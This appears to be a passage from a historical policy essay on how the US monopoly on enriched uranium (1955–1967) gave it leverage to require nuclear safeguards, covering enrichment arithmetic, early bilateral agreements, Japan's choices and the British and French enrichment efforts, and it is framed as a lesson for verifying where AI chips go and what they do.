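# The US enriched-uranium monopoly as leverage for nuclear safeguards, and its implications for AI chip verification

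## Enriched uranium, inspection and the argument from monopoly

From the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, the United States was the only large exporter of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which can also serve as the explosive in a nuclear weapon if it is enriched much further. American law therefore allowed sales only to governments that promised peaceful use, and those governments let inspectors check that they kept the promise. The inspectors were American at first and later came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and guard against its military use.

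A common explanation for why buyers accepted inspections is that they had nowhere else to buy enriched uranium. If so, a supplier should have less power to set conditions as competitors appear, and competitors did appear in the 1970s. A similar question now is whether a dominant exporter of AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, can insist on checking where its chips are or what they do, and how long it can keep doing so once buyers have other sources.

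### Enrichment and the yearly reload

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.711% by weight is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 readily splits when a slow neutron strikes it, and each split releases a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction going at a steady rate. The new neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 readily, so the fuel sits in a moderator, a material that slows them through repeated collisions. Every moderator also absorbs some neutrons.

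Krass (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a technical study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how a reactor's fuel limits the choice of moderator. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that the reactor has hardly any neutrons to spare, and only very pure graphite and heavy water (water containing deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen) absorb few enough of them at an acceptable cost. Ordinary "light" water absorbs too many, but it can be used with fuel containing about 3% uranium-235, because the chain reaction can then continue despite the losses. A utility that chooses a light-water reactor therefore avoids an expensive moderator but depends on an enrichment plant for its fuel, which it would not need with a natural-uranium reactor.

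The fuel also wears out, because fission uses up the uranium-235 and leaves fragments that absorb neutrons. Light-water reactors usually shut down about once a year to replace part of the core, according to *Control of Proliferation*, a 1977 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Krass estimates that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 27 tonnes a year of fuel enriched to 3%. An operator can stockpile a few reloads but must keep buying fuel for as long as the plant runs, whereas an AI chip works for years without another delivery.

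An enrichment plant splits uranium, called the feed, into a product richer in uranium-235 and a depleted remainder called the tails. Plants charge for the work of separation rather than for the weight of the product. In toll enrichment, the customer supplies its own uranium and pays a fee per separative work unit (SWU).

Scientists devised this measure in the early 1940s. They wanted a quantity that did not depend on where in the plant the uranium happened to be, and that roughly followed the plant's use of energy. They gave each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on *x*, the fraction of uranium-235 in it:

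V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered. For P kilograms of product, W of tails and F of feed:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Take 1 kg of fuel at 3%, made from natural uranium in a plant that leaves 0.2% in the tails. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out again, which fixes the amount of feed:

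F = (0.03 − 0.002) / (0.00711 − 0.002) ≈ 5.48 kg

Each kilogram of product takes 5.48 kg of feed and leaves 4.48 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 3.27 for the product, 6.19 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the separative work is 3.27 + 4.48 × 6.19 − 5.48 × 4.87, or about 4.3 SWU. Krass gets 4.25 because he counts atoms rather than weight, which makes natural uranium 0.72% uranium-235. For a yearly reload of 27 tonnes, the operator needs about 148 tonnes of natural uranium and 116,000 SWU.

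A buyer with plenty of natural uranium can use less separative work by letting the plant discard more of the uranium-235. At 0.3% tails, the same kilogram of fuel takes 6.6 kg of feed and only 3.4 SWU. But however much uranium the buyer supplies, each kilogram of 3% fuel takes at least about 1.8 SWU, so a light-water reactor owner who also owns a uranium mine still needs an enricher.

The arithmetic is also why the United States sold enriched uranium but kept the enrichment technology secret. A plant that performs a million SWU a year can fuel eight or nine large reactors. Krass calculates that the same plant, rearranged to make 90% enriched uranium, would produce about 4.4 tonnes a year, enough for 250 to 300 weapons.

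### What a buyer agreed to

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required an agreement for cooperation before significant nuclear exports. Its text, reproduced in *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation in the Civil Uses* (1957), obliged the foreign government to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, would not use the material for military purposes, and would not transfer it to anyone else except as the agreement allowed.

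The first agreements covered research reactors. In the US–Israeli agreement of July 1955, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), the US Atomic Energy Commission agreed to share information and to lease Israel up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%. The amount was small, and the Commission's rights over it were modest. Israel agreed to return the spent fuel, keep operating records, report every year and let Commission representatives "observe from time to time the condition and use" of the leased material.

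Power reactors raised a harder problem because uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, the other material for weapons. The Yankee plant in the United States, a small power station by later standards at 600 megawatts of heat, could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year, according to Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Commission. From 1956 the Commission therefore wrote much wider rights into its comprehensive agreements. Commission staff described these rights in papers printed with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings, *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). American inspectors could go "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for the material. The United States could review a facility's design, require adequate records and approve how spent fuel was reprocessed. Under a principle the staff called "pursuit", these rights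 extended to plutonium made from American fuel, and then to anything made with that plutonium. The buyer kept the right to use the plutonium for peaceful purposes under continuing inspection.

In practice the American embassy usually gave about three weeks' notice of a visit. Inspectors compared the facility's books with the Commission's, counted fuel elements, checked serial numbers where they had them, scanned selected elements for uranium-235 with a portable gamma-ray instrument and took samples home for analysis. These checks could deter a government from diverting material by making detection likely, but they could not physically stop it. *Control of Proliferation* notes that a government caught diverting material faced consequences. For example, the United States had the right to suspend the agreement and demand the material back.

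These safeguards are bilateral, meaning that the supplier itself holds the rights. The IAEA's statute gives the agency almost the same rights in almost the same words, and in 1963 the United States began transferring its inspections to the agency, starting with Japan. For some years after the transfers, inspections still covered only particular facilities and supplied items. A government could run an inspected reactor on American fuel next to an uninspected one that it had built without outside help.

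The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, closed that gap for its members. States without nuclear weapons accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material whatever its origin. In exchange, inspection became less intrusive, and *Control of Proliferation* records that the IAEA gained coverage of the whole fuel cycle but lost its unlimited access. States outside the treaty still had to accept inspection only of what they imported from its members, which Krass regards as a disincentive to join. Since 1978 American law has required more than the treaty does. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list nine criteria, including full-scope safeguards, that an agreement with a state without nuclear weapons must now meet unless the president grants an exemption. Accepting inspection was thus a much larger concession in 1980 than in 1955.

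### The monopoly argument

American officials did intend to use dependence on their uranium as leverage. SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, another chapter of the 1983 book, gives two reasons for the secrecy around enrichment: a national plant could give a country direct access to weapon-grade uranium, and it would free that country from reliance on American supply. That reliance "was supposed to play a central part in implementing the US safeguarding". This is evidence of Washington's plans, but it does not establish why buyers agreed.

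Spelled out, the argument that they agreed because of the monopoly needs five premises.

1. States that wanted nuclear power wanted reactors that run on enriched uranium.
2. Those reactors need fresh fuel every year, so a buyer could not accept the conditions, take one delivery and then ignore them.
3. Outside the Soviet bloc only the United States sold enriched uranium in quantity, and every other course was much worse.
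4. The United States would refuse fuel to a state that rejected inspection, and buyers believed this.
5. Buyers disliked inspection enough to have avoided it if they could have bought the same fuel without it.

The premise about yearly fuel is the most secure, since it follows from the physics. The preference for enriched-uranium reactors is less secure, because governments considered the fuel terms when choosing their reactors and could order a different type if they objected. Refusing to supply fuel would also have hurt the United States, which would lose the sale and might see the customer build something that no American could inspect. People tend to take the buyers' dislike of inspection for granted, but if buyers had not minded inspection, the monopoly would not be needed to explain why they accepted it.

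A simple inequality helps to keep these pieces apart. Let A be the worth of the American offer to a buyer before inspection enters the reckoning. Let c be the cost of inspection to that buyer, including any exposure of trade secrets, injury to national pride and loss of a military option. Let B be the worth of its outside option, the best course open to it if it refuses. The buyer accepts if

A − c ≥ B

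The supplier can therefore impose conditions with a burden of up to A − B, and this gap is its leverage. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the inequality only sets out the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 70 and c is 10. The buyer accepts, and would have accepted inspection three times as burdensome. If a new seller with no conditions raises B to 95, the buyer refuses unless the United States improves its offer by 5 or eases its conditions.

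The value of B depended on which alternatives a state had. It could look for another enricher, but for most of the period the other sellers either had little capacity to spare or were on the other side of the Cold War. It could also build a natural-uranium reactor if it could get the moderator and the uranium. Uranium itself was hard to monopolise. SIPRI describes a covert American attempt after the war to control all the world's exploitable deposits, abandoned partly because uranium turned up in many more places than anyone had known.

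A state could also build its own enrichment plant. Until the centrifuge matured, the only practical method was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas very little. Krass's formula for an ideal plant, with the separation he gives as typical of diffusion, implies about 1,100 stages in series to reach 3% enrichment. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge filled a U-shaped complex almost half a mile long. Few countries could contemplate building such a plant just for reactor fuel, though a country that also wanted bombs might have a second reason to build one. Lastly, a state could do without nuclear power and burn coal or oil.

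B also changes over time. Before ordering a reactor, a government can choose among all of these. Once it has paid for a light-water reactor, switching to most of them would mean abandoning the investment, so the supplier has more leverage over the tenth reload than over the first sale. A prudent buyer anticipates this and asks for a long contract.

### Rival explanations

Acceptance by itself shows only that c was no greater than A − B. A buyer with terrible alternatives and a buyer who barely minded inspection would both accept. Four other factors could also explain acceptance, either instead of the monopoly or together with it.

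The American offer may simply have been very good, because the fuel was cheap and grants came with the early research reactors. Seaborg's 1965 account to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is closer to this explanation than to one based on a strict monopoly. He attributed American influence to the "fortunate circumstance" that US technology and materials were "an extremely favorable means of generating nuclear power". He also expected materials to become available from other countries, and gave that as a reason to speed up work on international safeguards.

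Many buyers were also American allies or hoped for American protection. They could lose more in a quarrel over inspectors than the fuel was worth, and a rival enricher could not replace that protection.

Other suppliers may have asked for much the same thing. *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports*, a secret Canadian government paper, states that Canada, Britain and the United States all pursued a policy of safeguards on nuclear exports. If every seller demands equal inspection, the buyer chooses among them on price and quality, and leverage belongs to the suppliers as a group rather than to any one of them. The Commission's staff identified the weakness of such an arrangement in 1965: "Competition among suppliers in safeguards would create a major threat to the system."

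Or inspection may have cost buyers little money. The same staff judged that it could work without significantly affecting the price of electricity. They were assessing their own programme, and most of their experience was with small reactors, but counting fuel elements and weighing samples does not seem expensive. Political objections depended on who did the inspecting. Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the hearings, told American nuclear scientists that some governments saw IAEA inspection as "a symbol of second-class citizenship in the nuclear world". In its 1963 talks over a power station, India found American inspectors acceptable but strongly resisted international ones.

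The explanations come apart when the monopoly ends.

| Why buyers accepted inspection | What should follow once others sell enriched uranium |
|---|---|
| They had nowhere else to buy | Buyers who dislike inspection move to sellers who ask for less, or the United States relaxes its conditions to keep them |
| The American offer was cheap and generous | Acceptance lasts while American terms are the best, and weakens when they worsen, even before a rival is ready |
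| They depended on American protection | Allies go on accepting; states with less need of protection leave first |
| Other suppliers asked for the same | A change of supplier brings no relief, and acceptance weakens only if one seller breaks ranks |
| Inspection cost them little | Little changes, and buyers accept similar inspection even from sellers without market power |

A clean test is difficult for two reasons. First, a list of states with American agreements includes only those for which the inequality held. A government that wanted weapons had a very high c, because inspection threatened its weapons programme, and it had the strongest reason to pay for a natural-uranium reactor or an enrichment plant. The refusals therefore reveal as much about the limits of leverage as the agreements do. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force just as the monopoly was ending, so a member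 that kept admitting inspectors in the 1970s may have been honouring the treaty rather than yielding to a supplier. States that stayed outside the treaty, and agreements made before 1970, offer better evidence.

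## The first American agreements, 1955–1958: cheap fuel in exchange for inspection

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear knowledge share its peaceful uses, an idea that became known as Atoms for Peace. To carry this out, the United States began to export enriched uranium, which it had until then made mainly for weapons. By June 1958 it had signed agreements with 43 countries, and its terms had included safeguards from the start. These first agreements should show whether buyers accepted inspection because they had no other supplier.

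### From weapons material to export policy

The National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials discussed defence and foreign policy, considered atomic power abroad on 10 February 1955. The policy paper on the subject said that American capacity to produce uranium-235 gave the country "a commanding international position in the nuclear power field" (National Security Council, 1955).

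The discussion was mostly about prestige, the Soviet Union and cost. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said that giving up Atoms for Peace would be "altogether disastrous" for foreign policy, and he feared the Soviets would get ahead. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, worried about security and expense and wanted to drop, for the time being, the idea of building power plants abroad. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, explained that advanced countries such as Belgium would pay for their own reactors and receive American advice. Eisenhower thought atomic power might already make economic sense where coal was expensive, and cited a report that coal cost $62 a ton in Paris. The minutes of this item contain no mention of inspection, though the same people discussed it at length later in the meeting, when they turned to disarmament.

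The Council adopted the policy a month later, on 10 March. Members argued mainly over whether to sell nuclear material or give it away, according to that day's minutes (National Security Council, 1955). The Treasury and the budget office feared that foreign governments would all ask for free material, so they wanted sale or lease in all but exceptional cases. Eisenhower disliked the restriction. The final text preferred sale or lease but allowed other transfers where these better served American interests. Officials who were ready to give fuel away were not trying to get the highest price from a monopoly, though they may still have wanted customers to depend on American supply.

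The policy went out as NSC 5507/2. Two years later the State Department and AEC (1957), the AEC being the Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed it in a secret progress report and listed its six objectives:

- to keep the American lead in civil nuclear technology, above all in power;
- to speed up nuclear development in friendly countries;
- to draw the non-communist countries closer together;
- to keep the Soviet Union from exploiting civil nuclear energy to its own advantage;
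- to secure American supplies of uranium and other raw materials for nuclear fuel;
- to keep nuclear material out of non-peaceful uses.

The policy limited exports to material "not of weapons quality" and put military needs first, so foreign buyers could have only what the weapons programme could spare. Its standard conditions were that used fuel be reprocessed in American plants, or in others under acceptable international arrangements, and that there be adequate accounting and inspection. The Council spent its time on matters other than inspection.

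### The fuel offers

Over the next three years Washington made its offer larger and cheaper. The table combines the terms that the State Department and AEC reported with those in a second progress report, which covers December 1957 to June 1958. Lay, the Council's executive secretary, circulated the second report in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

| Date | American offer |
|---|---|
| From mid-1955 | Research-reactor fuel on lease, typically up to 6 kg of uranium-235 at no more than 20% enrichment |
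| August 1955 | A price of $25 per gram of uranium-235 |
| February 1956 | 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for use abroad |
| October 1956 | 5,000 kg of that amount for the planned IAEA |
| November 1956 | About $16 per gram at 20% enrichment, and proportionately less for lower enrichments; purchase of the buyer's plutonium at $12 per gram; fuel commitments for roughly the economic life of a power reactor |
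| March 1958 | Enrichment of up to 90% for research and test reactors, if the country accepted the stricter safeguards of the power agreements |

The progress report dates the 20,000 kg to February 1955, but this seems to be an error. Eisenhower's later *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available* dates the announcement to 22 February 1956. He set aside 40,000 kg at that time for use at home and abroad, and added 59,800 kg in the later statement.

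The additional material was needed. By early 1957 the United States had promised about 11,200 kg of the first 20,000 kg, including the IAEA's share and an allowance for fuel in transit or in processing. Another 4,000 kg or so would be in American factories, being made into fuel elements. That left less than 5,000 kg for all the power reactors Western Europe was planning.

In November 1956 the United States cut its price for enriched uranium by 36%, although no rival seller had forced it to. The value of the 6 kg in a typical research agreement fell from $150,000 to $96,000. Officials said they wanted foreign customers to have terms as close as possible to those of American utilities, and to be able to work out what nuclear power would cost them. Equal treatment also had a drawback for Washington, which could no longer reward a cooperative government with cheaper fuel or charge a difficult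 one more.

The offer to buy plutonium helped with both cost and control. At $12 per gram, the plutonium from a reactor like the Yankee plant would earn its owner more than $1.2 million a year. The owner would also hand over the material that inspectors were meant to watch. The State Department and AEC presented the payment as part of fuel-cycle economics and promised that the United States would use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. A natural inference from how the scheme worked is that it also kept plutonium out of foreign stockpiles.

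Long-term supply commitments reduced American leverage. To help customers finance reactors, the United States offered assured fuel supplies for about as long as each reactor would run. It kept the right to stop supply if a buyer broke the agreement, but gave up much of its freedom to add conditions later.

### Many agreements, few power reactors

The State Department and AEC counted 43 agreements as of February 1957, but their lists contain 41, made up of research agreements with 33 countries and power agreements with eight. They also reported talks on power agreements with 15 more countries, although they named 16, and talks on research agreements with five.

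Lay's table lists 29 research and 12 power agreements in force by June 1958, covering 39 countries and West Berlin. Another four research and two power agreements had been signed but were not yet in force.

For most of the governments that signed, an agreement meant one small reactor at a university or institute, or a reactor they had not yet ordered. By early 1957, twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors from six American manufacturers. In the first half of 1958, no one announced a new export sale of a power reactor.

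Inspection was even slower to start. By February 1957 the United States had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country, and its inspectors had carried out no inspections under the agreements, so the governments that signed in 1955 and 1956 had agreed to inspection before anyone had experienced it. By mid-1958 the inspectors had watched the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad and had met no difficulties. Even so, the agencies warned that inspection "remains potentially a serious political problem".

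### What officials said about dependence

In secret papers from 1957, American officials came close to saying that they used fuel dependence as a means of control. The State Department and AEC reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, were reluctant to become too closely tied to the United States. Both seemed to be planning domestic or "uncontrolled" sources of nuclear material, which would bring "relative freedom" from American influence. France and West Germany showed similar interests but were also strongly interested in enriched-uranium reactors. The two agencies clearly took it for granted that a country fuelled by the United States would be easier to influence.

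A year later, in the report that Lay circulated, officials worried that the monopoly could hurt sales, because other countries might hesitate to commit themselves to reactors that needed enriched uranium "if this fuel is available only from the U.S." They hoped that American policies on fuel supply and price would reassure these customers. In the inequality A − c ≥ B, being the only seller lowered B, the worth of the buyer's alternatives, but it also lowered A, the worth of the American offer, for buyers who feared dependence.

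The Commission also worked on reactors that would have reduced this dependence. In January 1957 it invited American industry to propose demonstration plants and expressed a special interest in designs that used natural uranium and heavy water. It also studied ways to recycle plutonium, so that a reactor might start on enriched fuel and then run on natural uranium mixed with the plutonium it had produced. The stated reason was that foreign customers wanted such designs. A government that counted on the yearly reload to keep inspectors in place would have had reason to avoid this research. But a natural-uranium reactor from an American company, unlike one from a British company, would still have come under an American agreement. The Commission, which was not a neutral judge, also repeatedly found in its studies that enriched fuel gave cheaper power.

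Officials had limited expectations of the safeguards. In December 1957 the National Security Council considered whether to explore placing American civilian plants under IAEA inspection if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1957), Strauss objected that inspection was meant mainly to keep plutonium from civilian reactors out of weapons, and that it made no sense for a country that might use such plutonium in weapons itself. The Council dropped the idea and added to the policy a statement that only safeguarded disarmament agreements could control national weapons programmes.

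Officials believed that supply brought influence, and they made inspection a condition of supply. But nobody argued, in either progress report or in the Council's 1955 discussions, that buyers would accept inspection because they had no other source of fuel. SIPRI's later judgement that reliance on American enrichment was supposed to play a central part in safeguarding goes further than these records.

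A decision from March 1958 shows more directly that the Commission traded fuel for inspection rights. American manufacturers were having trouble making sound fuel elements at 20% enrichment, and more highly enriched fuel would make research reactors more efficient. The Commission agreed to supply uranium enriched to as much as 90%, up to 8 kg of uranium-235 per core, to countries that had accepted, or would now accept, the comprehensive safeguards in the power agreements. By accepting stricter inspection, a country with only a research agreement could thus get better fuel, which no other Western supplier could have matched.

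### Japan's choice

Japan is a good test because it had industry, little domestic fuel and, as it turned out, an alternative. Its research agreement with the United States took effect in December 1955. An American company built Japan's first research reactor, which started up in August 1957, and another American company had a contract to build the second.

Japan then sought a comprehensive agreement covering power reactors and asked for 7,000 kg of uranium-235. After long talks, the United States settled on 2,700 kg over ten years, enough for several research reactors, three experimental power reactors and one full-scale plant. It left out projects it did not consider firm, including two 40,000-ton nuclear-powered tankers that Japan hoped to finish in 1965 and 1966. The 2,700 kg would make about 90 tonnes of fuel at 3% enrichment, or a little over three yearly reloads for a modern 1,000-megawatt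 reactor. The cut shows that Washington could ration its customers' fuel, but Lay's report attributes it to how far the projects had advanced, not to inspection.

Meanwhile Japan was negotiating with Britain. It told the Americans that it intended to buy a 150-megawatt British power reactor of the Calder Hall type, which used graphite and natural uranium. Its first American power reactor would be an experimental one of 15 to 20 megawatts. So Japan planned to get most of its early nuclear capacity from the one Western supplier whose reactor needed no American fuel. It also signed the American agreement and accepted the inspection that came with it.

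Japan's view of inspection is harder to establish. Some evidence comes from the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the Commission's archives, lists Japan among the countries that saw a need for safeguards, and also among those concerned with matters such as assured supply and dependence on suppliers. The American progress reports are consistent with this, since they record Japanese unease about depending on the United States but no Japanese objection to inspectors.

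Japan still faced inspection when it bought from Britain. By February 1957, Britain's draft power agreement with Japan included safeguards comparable to the American ones. Ozga reports, however, that Britain required no safeguards on the natural uranium in its reactor sales to Japan and Italy. These accounts can both be right if British safeguards covered the reactor and the plutonium it made but not the fresh fuel. In that case, Japan gained a second supplier and somewhat lighter inspection, and it is unclear which mattered more to the Japanese government. A buyer that mainly wanted to avoid inspectors would still have had little reason to sign with the Americans.

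Italy was in a similar position. Edison Volta, a Milan utility, had placed a conditional order for an American reactor modelled on the Yankee plant, while a publicly owned utility expected a British consortium to build it a full-scale plant. Six American and three British companies bid for a third Italian project. Britain was a serious rival to the United States in selling reactors, though no Western country was in supplying enriched uranium.

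### The monopoly against the other explanations

The United States clearly had a large lead in enriched uranium. It offered the new IAEA 5,000 kg of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. It is less clear whether this lead explains why governments accepted inspection.

The rival explanations are more convincing for research reactors. The fuel was too little to matter much militarily. Its 6 kg of uranium-235 was less than half of what a weapon would need on the figures that Krass uses, and at 20% enrichment it would have needed further enrichment first. A government with no plans for a weapon gave up little by letting Americans inspect it, and received money and training in return. In the first half of 1958 alone, the United States committed grants of $350,000 each to eight countries, among them Austria, Greece, Israel and West Germany. Such a grant could pay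 for most of a small reactor, since three years earlier Strauss had expected one for a scientific conference in Geneva to cost no more than $400,000. The school for foreign engineers at Argonne, near Chicago, had enrolled 328 foreign students by June 1958. With this aid on offer, many of these governments would probably have accepted the conditions even if someone else had sold the same uranium.

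Alliances are just as hard to rule out as an explanation for these agreements. Of the 39 countries with American agreements in force in June 1958, twelve belonged to NATO, twelve were Latin American members of the inter-American defence treaty, and eight more, including Japan, Pakistan and Australia, had other defence treaties with the United States. Only seven had no such treaty: Austria, Israel, Lebanon, South Africa, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. This is partly because Washington designed the programme for friendly countries, but most of these governments still had reasons other than fuel to please the United States.

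At the 1956 statute conference, Ozga writes, India led an effort to limit IAEA safeguards, which it called discriminatory, and Ceylon, Egypt and Indonesia supported it. The State Department and AEC wrote in 1957 that India "appears determined to avoid safeguards". None of the four countries is listed among those with American agreements in force or signed as of June 1958, although Ceylon and India had both been in talks the year before. Governments with the strongest objections to safeguards would be missing from any list of agreements, which could explain these absences. The alliance explanation fits equally well, because none of the four had a defence treaty with the United States.

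Egypt could also get help from the Soviet Union, whose agreements in this period included no formal inspection but required countries to return spent fuel. Many recipients complained of delays, high prices and unreliable equipment. The Soviet Union was barely an alternative for most countries, because outside the Soviet bloc and China, only Egypt and Yugoslavia had received Soviet offers that went beyond isotopes and training.

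The monopoly argument is more plausible for power reactors. Ozga finds in the Commission's papers that poorer countries raised no significant objections in talks over bilateral agreements, while developed ones saw controls on uranium as an infringement of sovereignty and were reluctant to buy anything that the seller or the IAEA would inspect. At the statute conference, Switzerland proposed limits on the agency's power to review reactor designs, with support from West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. All four nevertheless had American agreements, and all but Sweden had one that covered power. As the monopoly argument predicts, they accepted conditions they would have preferred to weaken in order to get enriched uranium, which only the United States could supply in quantity.

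We would also expect this if every Western supplier had asked for similar terms. By early 1957 Britain was writing comparable safeguards into its drafts, and Canada had told prospective buyers that it planned to require safeguards on its uranium. Where suppliers' terms differed, buyers used the differences to negotiate. Ozga notes that there was no single model agreement, so the controls themselves became bargaining chips, and American officials recognised that they were at a disadvantage against Britain because it placed no controls on natural uranium.

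The American threat to withhold fuel was also never tested. Neither progress report describes a case in which the United States refused a government enriched uranium for rejecting inspection. Buyers may have believed that it would, since the law required safeguards, or they may not have minded inspection. It is difficult to tell which.

The United States was already easing some of its conditions to sell reactors while it still had no serious Western competitor in enriched uranium. The Commission did close gaps in its accounting as it gained experience. In 1956, for instance, it recognised that the early agreements gave it little or no control over plutonium that a reactor produced outside the American-supplied fuel elements. But over the same years it dropped requirements that restricted what kind of nuclear project a customer could have. Ozga attributes this to a foreign reactor programme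 that was short of orders. Her explanation is a later reading of the archives, but it agrees with what officials wrote at the time about customers who hesitated to depend on the United States.

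## Britain, France and the plan for a European enrichment plant, 1954–1967

While the United States was signing its first agreements, Britain was finishing an enrichment plant and France was looking for a way to build one. A second Western seller would have reduced American leverage by giving buyers an alternative. By 1967 both countries had working plants, but neither seriously rivaled the United States as a seller of reactor fuel. The United States had protected its position by keeping the enrichment process secret and by selling fuel so cheaply that building a new plant seemed wasteful. The secrecy and low prices deterred governments that wanted only fuel, but they did not stop France, which also wanted nuclear weapons.

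### Britain's plant at Capenhurst

After the war Britain asked for American help with an enrichment plant, but the United States refused. Britain then built a gaseous diffusion plant alone at Capenhurst, in north-west England, and brought it into operation between 1954 and 1957. SIPRI explains that the plant's purpose was military. Weapons designers preferred highly enriched uranium for the fission trigger of a hydrogen bomb, but Britain had so little of it that its scientists made a plutonium trigger instead. They tested it successfully in 1957.

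American officials disagreed about how much competition Britain offered. In January 1956 Livingston Merchant, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, reminded colleagues that Europeans could turn to Britain for material and assistance. At the same meeting Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that the British diffusion plant "does not work" and that the United States effectively had a monopoly. *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (Skogmar 1999) quotes the exchange from the American minutes. Libby's verdict is weak evidence because he was arguing against sharing the technology and the British had not yet finished the plant.

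Britain's own purchases suggest that it had little enriched uranium to export. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor as chairman of the Commission, told Eisenhower that the British wanted to buy American uranium-235 for the next ten to twelve years. They would first buy about fourteen tons, more than half of what Eisenhower had offered to all foreign buyers together in 1956. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the contract would spare Britain from building a gaseous diffusion plant, presumably in addition to Capenhurst. The British proposed to pay in plutonium, which the Americans needed for small weapons.

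The reactors Britain sold abroad ran on natural uranium, so they needed nothing from the enrichment plant at Capenhurst. The plant made almost no difference to a buyer who wanted a light-water reactor.

### France asks for help

France, too, had begun with natural-uranium reactors, which supplied it with plutonium. It had no experience of diffusion, and an enrichment plant would be very expensive. At the end of 1954 the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, asked Britain for diffusion technology. The British were keen, Skogmar writes, because they hoped to sell France reactors in return. But the Americans objected, and in February 1955 Britain had to refuse.

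The United States based its objection on the secret agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill had made at Quebec in 1943, under which neither country would pass nuclear information to third parties without the other's consent. Although the United States had stopped sharing such information with Britain in 1946, when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, it used the agreement to block the transfer of a process that the British had put into operation without American help.

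Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior CEA official who was present at the refusal, saw it as the first sign that the Americans opposed a French bomb. Skogmar thinks they had broader reasons for controlling enrichment. The timing fits Goldschmidt's reading, since the French government had just permitted secret studies of a nuclear weapon and a nuclear submarine. But Washington was keeping diffusion secret from everyone, including governments with no such plans.

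### The proposal for a joint plant

France next sought partners among its neighbours. In April 1955 its foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, suggested a Franco-German plant to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who gave an evasive answer. In July the French took the idea to the six states that already pooled their coal and steel: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. The Six had begun to negotiate a common market and a joint atomic energy organisation, Euratom. Deschamps traces the proposal's history in *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*.

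The French estimated that the plant would cost about 50 billion francs and take five to seven years to build. It would also need an enormous amount of electricity. According to Skogmar, the American enrichment plants used about 12% of the electricity generated in the United States in 1956. Western Europe expected to run short of energy, which was largely why it was interested in nuclear power.

At first the Six were enthusiastic. In November 1955 their experts, led by Louis Armand, the head of the French railways, agreed unanimously that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium. The French wanted construction to start by early 1957. The Spaak Report of April 1956, the blueprint for Euratom and the European Economic Community, called for a plant as soon as possible. But the Six did not set up a study group until September, and by December the French foreign ministry admitted that its partners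 would probably reject the plant because of the price of uranium-235.

### Cheap fuel instead of technology

Some American officials had wanted to help Europe build the plant. Under their plan, set out in the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Office of European Regional Affairs* (6 December 1955), the United States would provide blueprints, technical help and loans if the Six created a supranational authority to run the plant and accepted inspection to keep its product in peaceful use. The office argued that Europeans would eventually learn to enrich uranium themselves, so the United States should trade away its monopoly for lasting controls while it still had one.

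Gerard Smith, the secretary of state's adviser on atomic energy, replied two days later that this would mean "giving up our monopoly on marketable enriched uranium". He also argued that American uranium should be much cheaper than anything Europe could make, because the weapons programme was paying off the cost of the big American plants. Smith did not rule out a European plant, and listed a British-built one among the alternatives.

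Dulles and his advisers discussed the matter with the Commission on 25 January 1956. Merchant warned that Europe was determined to become independent with or without American help, and that what the United States could offer was "a wasting asset". Thomas Murray, another commissioner, thought preventing more countries from making weapons would require keeping the French out of gaseous diffusion. Strauss suggested supplying Europe with material at a price so low that Europeans would have no reason to produce their own.

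Four weeks later Eisenhower made his offer of 20,000 kg. Deschamps regards this as an attempt to dissuade the Six, especially France, from building an enrichment plant. In March Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who led the negotiations, conceded that the offer had made a European plant less important.

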